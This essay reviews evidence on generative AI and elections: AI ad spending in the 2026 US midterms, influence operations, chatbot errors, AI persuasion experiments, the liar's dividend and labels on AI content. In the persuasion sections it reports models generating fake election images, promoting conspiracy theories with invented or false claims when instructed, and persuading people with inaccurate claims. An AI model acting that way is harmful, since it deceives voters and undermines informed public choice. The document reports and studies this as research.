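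The Russian campaign relied more on people. Its operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and they ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Some of its claims spread far enough that officials denied them, but this isn't evidence that the claims changed anyone's vote. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches.

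The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots for its August 2026 brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* It asked them about election conspiracy theories and asked them to make deceptive images, including one of a dumpster full of ballots (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Ahmed, who worked on the study, writes that the chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own, and chatbots were still producing fake election images in October. The tests are good evidence that fakes were easy to get, but they don't measure how many people asked for one or how many voters saw the results.

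### The US midterms of 2026

American campaigns used AI in the November 2026 midterms on a scale that removes one of Simon and Altay's reasons for expecting it to have little effect. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent about $50,000 on AI-made adverts in the 2024 elections, as reported in Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026). The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that spending in the new cycle had reached at least $80 million, across at least 164 adverts, by early September 2026.

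Spending on AI-generated political adverts for the 2026 US midterms had reached $137 million by mid-October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The group had found 220 of these adverts by then, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, so average spending was about $620,000 per advert. The total after the election was $187 million, and 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

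The money bought exposure, so the difficulty of getting noticed, on which Altay's argument relies heavily, matters less here than it does for a stranger's post on X. But the $187 million total doesn't measure misinformation, because it includes any advert that AI generated or enhanced. It is also modest by the standards of American politics, equal to a little over 1% of the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay say was spent in the whole 2024 cycle. More than 70% of AI campaign videos didn't disclose their use of AI, according to a report that Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

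The Senate race in Texas became the main example. Republican adverts made with AI showed the Democrat, James Talarico, as a radical who defaced Bibles. He replied with an advert in which he walked past televisions playing the attacks and denied their claims, and with another that carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". According to Shuham, Democrats generally took this approach, avoiding AI adverts and using the Republican ones as evidence that their opponents didn't care about the truth.

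Talarico won, and Republicans lost races up and down the ballot. An NPR story by Javaid (2026) is titled *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, but the losses alone can't establish that the adverts didn't sway voters. Talarico may have won because it was a bad year for Republicans, even if the adverts lost him some votes. The adverts may also have backfired, which would mean they affected voters in a way their makers didn't want. The earlier field experiments, in which political advertising barely changed votes, are better evidence that the adverts did little, although those experiments tested ordinary adverts rather than AI-generated ones.

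Only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot to get information about the midterms, according to Pew Research Center data that Bode and Groome cite. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome still considered basic questions about AI's reliability and effectiveness unresolved.

### Why the alarm returns

Two months before the midterms, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared voters would fall for fakes and also start to doubt what was real. Simon and Altay see such warnings as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and institutions overreact to a new technology, learn little from it, and do the same with the next one. Radio and Photoshop both raised fears of mass deception.

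Simon and Altay think many people also have something to gain from bold claims. AI companies look more impressive to investors if their products seem powerful enough to decide elections, much as social media companies profited when advertisers believed the platforms could steer users. Researchers who predict disaster get more coverage than cautious ones, and coverage can bring funding. Reporters turn to computer scientists for predictions about society, although these scientists' expertise is in the technology. Fighting deepfakes can also give politicians a welcome distraction from inequality and other hard problems.

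This is plausible, but sceptics have incentives too, because reassurance can also attract headlines. Two of the causes that Simon and Altay list are not really biases. One is the belief that technologies are easiest to steer before they become entrenched, which Simon and Altay consider reasonable. The other is the experience of journalists and activists in fragile democracies who have already seen governments and mobs use digital technology against people. They may know more about the danger than a researcher in Zurich or Oxford.

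### What the alarm costs

In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay (2025) worry first that people watching for deepfakes of candidates may overlook the fake nudes that harassers make of women. These images can drive women out of public life. People may also pay less attention to restrictive voter ID laws, purges of the electoral roll, gerrymandering and voter intimidation. Simon and Altay think these threats probably outweigh anything AI can currently do to an election.

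In an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center gives some support to Simon and Altay's ranking. He says that the Trump administration had itself spread falsehoods about elections and had cut the training and free services that helped local officials keep elections secure. But the Brennan Center works on both election security and AI, so attention to one need not reduce attention to the other. Fear of political deepfakes might even help the women Simon and Altay have in mind, if it leads to laws that also cover sexual deepfakes.

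Simon and Altay also expect alarm about AI misinformation to produce bad laws, because a government rushing to stop it may restrict legitimate speech. They think alarm could also make people doubt honest election results. In a survey about the 2024 US election, four in five respondents were worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI tended to worry more. This doesn't establish that the news caused the worry, since worried people may read more about AI. Even so, a losing candidate's supporters could be drawn to the explanation that AI decided the election, whether or not it did. Simon and Altay expect the effects of alarm to be small compared with the other causes of declining trust.

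They also concede that the warnings may have done some good, and that overreacting to the risks of AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. If the warnings made platforms, AI companies and fact-checkers more watchful in 2024, the people who raised the alarm deserve part of the credit for the low counts, and the year was a less clean test of the 2023 prediction than it first appears. Cheap fakes were still common, so the extra vigilance may have changed how people made misinformation more than how much they made.

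## Do persuasive chatbots and loss of trust weaken the argument?

A chatbot can mislead its user directly, without anyone spreading a false story, and it can answer the user's objections. *Misinformation reloaded?* discussed chatbots' mistakes in a few lines and did not include AI companions among the four fears it listed. Simon and Altay discuss both in *Don't Panic (Yet)*.

### Chatbot errors and AI companions

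In 2024, the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked five AI models about the US election and found that the answers were often inaccurate or misleading. Other researchers found similar problems before that year's European elections, and somewhat fewer before the British election. Simon and Altay think such errors may be harder to catch than errors in search results, because users often get one answer instead of a list and chatbots state false information as confidently as true information.

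Their main reply is that people already cope with unreliable informants. Friends and colleagues often get things wrong, and listeners judge what they hear by what they already know, the quality of the arguments and how reliable the speaker has been. Companies can also design chatbots to refuse some questions or link to sources.

This works better for political opinions than for practical facts. Party loyalty won't stop someone from believing a chatbot that gives them the wrong registration deadline, and they may find out too late. A popular chatbot could also repeat the same mistake to thousands of people, while a friend would mislead only a few. Simon and Altay concede in a footnote that the harm could be larger if chatbots take up time people would have spent on better sources, though they think chatbots are probably more accurate on average than some of the sources people use now. The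 Brennan Center's finding that chatbots resisted election conspiracy theories gives that view some support.

Some people worry that users will trust an AI companion enough to adopt the political views it expresses. Simon and Altay doubt that many people will form such close bonds. There is little evidence that people change their politics much even to match a spouse's, since most choose a partner who already agrees with them, and Simon and Altay see little reason to expect a chatbot to have more influence. They think a companion is more likely to echo its user's views, which could entrench those views.

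Comparing a companion app to a spouse is reasonable, but people choose a spouse partly for shared views and probably don't choose an app that way. The company behind the app can also change the app's behavior for every user at once. Simon and Altay admit they can't rule out a company manipulating its own system for political reasons, though they expect most attempts to be noticed and cause a backlash.

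### Can a conversation change someone's mind?

Altay was testing persuasive chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Altay, Hacquin and colleagues (2021), in *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines*, had 701 people in France use a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccines. A few minutes with it improved their attitudes to vaccination and their intentions to get vaccinated. The chatbot gave prepared answers that vaccine specialists had approved, and the participants were younger and more educated than the population, according to CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*. (CNRS is France's national research organisation.)

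Altay and colleagues also gave people rebuttals of common arguments against genetically modified food. Attitudes toward the food became much more positive, especially among people who had been most hostile. This happened whether participants saw all the arguments at once or chose them through a chatbot, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than the format.

Newer models do persuade people more in conversation than through a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, with 76,977 responses, in which British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o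 remained.

Altay's case against AI persuasion relies heavily on adverts and other one-way messages, which limits how far that evidence applies to chatbots. Unlike the British experiments, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the British experiments were far larger.

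Hackenburg and colleagues' results on personalisation support Altay. Giving the models information about the user, or training them on such information, added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect and never more than one point. Giving users lots of information worked much better. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

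However, the chatbots' claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. But this is a weak test, because that instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

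In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. These figures, which a co-author gave to Science in Poland, are roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

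Someone who moves from 10 to 13 on this scale still prefers the other candidate, so a three-point move doesn't mean that 3% of people changed their vote. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than that of campaign adverts. The effect reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Altay's evidence from presidential campaigns may therefore be a poor guide to questions that voters have thought about less.

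### Beating the experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

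The AI won by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This fits Simon and Altay's view that persuasion rarely leads to lasting change, although 1.9 points is a lot to remain after one conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

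These experiments are harder to reconcile with Simon and Altay's claim that people check what they hear. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. Pfänder and Altay found that people distinguish true headlines from false ones fairly well, but readers can often judge a headline from general knowledge. Few people can judge a statistic about housing policy that way, especially when a dozen more claims follow it.

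### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Simon and Altay suggest that language models may be more persuasive when the evidence is on their side. They cite an earlier experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones. But they leave the question open and note that a model can cherry-pick facts.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. This chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective in both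 directions and promoted the theories just as readily.

The truth had some advantage. Very large changes in belief, of 40 points or more, were about twice as common when the chatbot argued against the theory. After the chatbot had argued for the theory, a second conversation correcting the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers arranged that correction immediately, and someone misled outside the study might never get one.

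Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and barely affected its ability to debunk. It could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models that they could invent evidence, and found large differences between them when the task was to promote a theory:

| Model | Attempted to promote the theory | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
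|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. This complicates Altay's emphasis on demand, because the developer's choices about the model determined whether similar people came to believe a theory more or less. But the participants already found their theories about half plausible, so the experiments didn't test whether a chatbot could create belief in someone with no inclination towards it.

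The results were more consistent with Altay's work on reputation. Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a conversation promoting the theory, it rose by less than 9 points for each of the three models that usually complied, and none of these increases was statistically significant. If people don't pass on what a chatbot has convinced them of, anyone who wants to spread a false belief has to arrange a conversation with each person.

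### Who would have the conversation?

Simon and Altay point out that researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, and say it "remains unclear" whether anyone would engage in the same way without payment. Participants in the voter experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Simon and Altay add that it costs more to expose voters to a persuasive chatbot than to an ordinary campaign message. They also expect people to dismiss chatbots they think are biased, as many conspiracy theorists already dismiss Wikipedia. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this last point with an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics.

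Political use still appears limited. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI to get news, up from 5% in a smaller set of countries a year earlier. In the US, 8% of adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms. If each of them had a conversation as persuasive as the ones about Harris and Trump, and every chatbot favoured the same candidate, a three-point shift among them would move the average preference of all adults by 0.24 points. About 0.08 points would remain a month later. The true effect is presumably smaller, because real chatbots mostly answer questions without trying to win votes.

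But this could change quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. They add that campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. American campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, so they have a cheap way to start these conversations, though many voters will ignore the texts.

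The difficulty of reaching people also protects voters mainly from outsiders. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience, and could decide which positions its model will argue for. To address this, Simon and Altay rely on regulation and on someone noticing what the company is doing, rather than on the difficulty of getting attention.

### Doubt and the liar's dividend

AI might do damage by making people doubt what is real, even if nobody believes the fakes. One form of this is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In five survey experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that American politicians could recover some support after a scandal by calling the story misinformation. This worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, the kind of evidence deepfakes might be expected to undermine.

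Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but think AI adds little to it. Politicians have always denied embarrassing facts, and whether people believe the denial depends mainly on whether they already trust the politician. Investigators can also compare a disputed video with other footage and with witnesses' accounts. These checks help people who are willing to be convinced, but a loyal supporter may only want an excuse to dismiss the video, and "it's AI" becomes more plausible as fakes improve.

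Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment on distrust of media in general. People who had seen a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. Participants also became less confident that they could tell real from fake, whether their video was authentic or not. They watched only one short clip and the researchers did not follow up with them, so the effect may have passed quickly.

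Simon and Altay predict that people will respond to such doubts by relying more on sources they trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested a similar prediction with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two picture quizzes. One asked them to identify AI-generated images, and the other asked where real photographs had been taken. Readers who took the AI quiz got only 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

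The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered their trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche*, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. Yet over the next three days these readers visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more than the comparison group. After five months they were also about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions (1.1 percentage points).

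Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and AI makes every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit the damage. Suppose a newspaper's error is 1 and a rival's is 3, and AI raises them to 1.5 and 5. Readers then have less reason to trust the newspaper but more reason to choose it over the rival.

This is encouraging for Altay, but 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper. Heavy readers accounted for the extra visits, and light readers showed no change. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people do if they have no trusted outlet to return to, the situation that worries Simon and Altay too.

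### Labels on AI content

Labelling AI content, one possible remedy, can add to the doubt. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of a "false" label. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

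Since people already doubt true news too much, a label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike could do harm. Altay and Gilardi recommend caution with labels and say platforms need to explain what the labels mean. A reader can't tell from the words "AI-generated" whether a journalist used AI to tidy a sentence or someone used it to invent a story.

Labels also seem to do little against persuasive arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, so far, researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Readers may treat the label as a warning when they see only a headline, but judge an argument by its content. The extra doubt that labels create may also fall mostly on honest publishers, because many news organisations already label their AI content, while people who make fakes have good reason not to.
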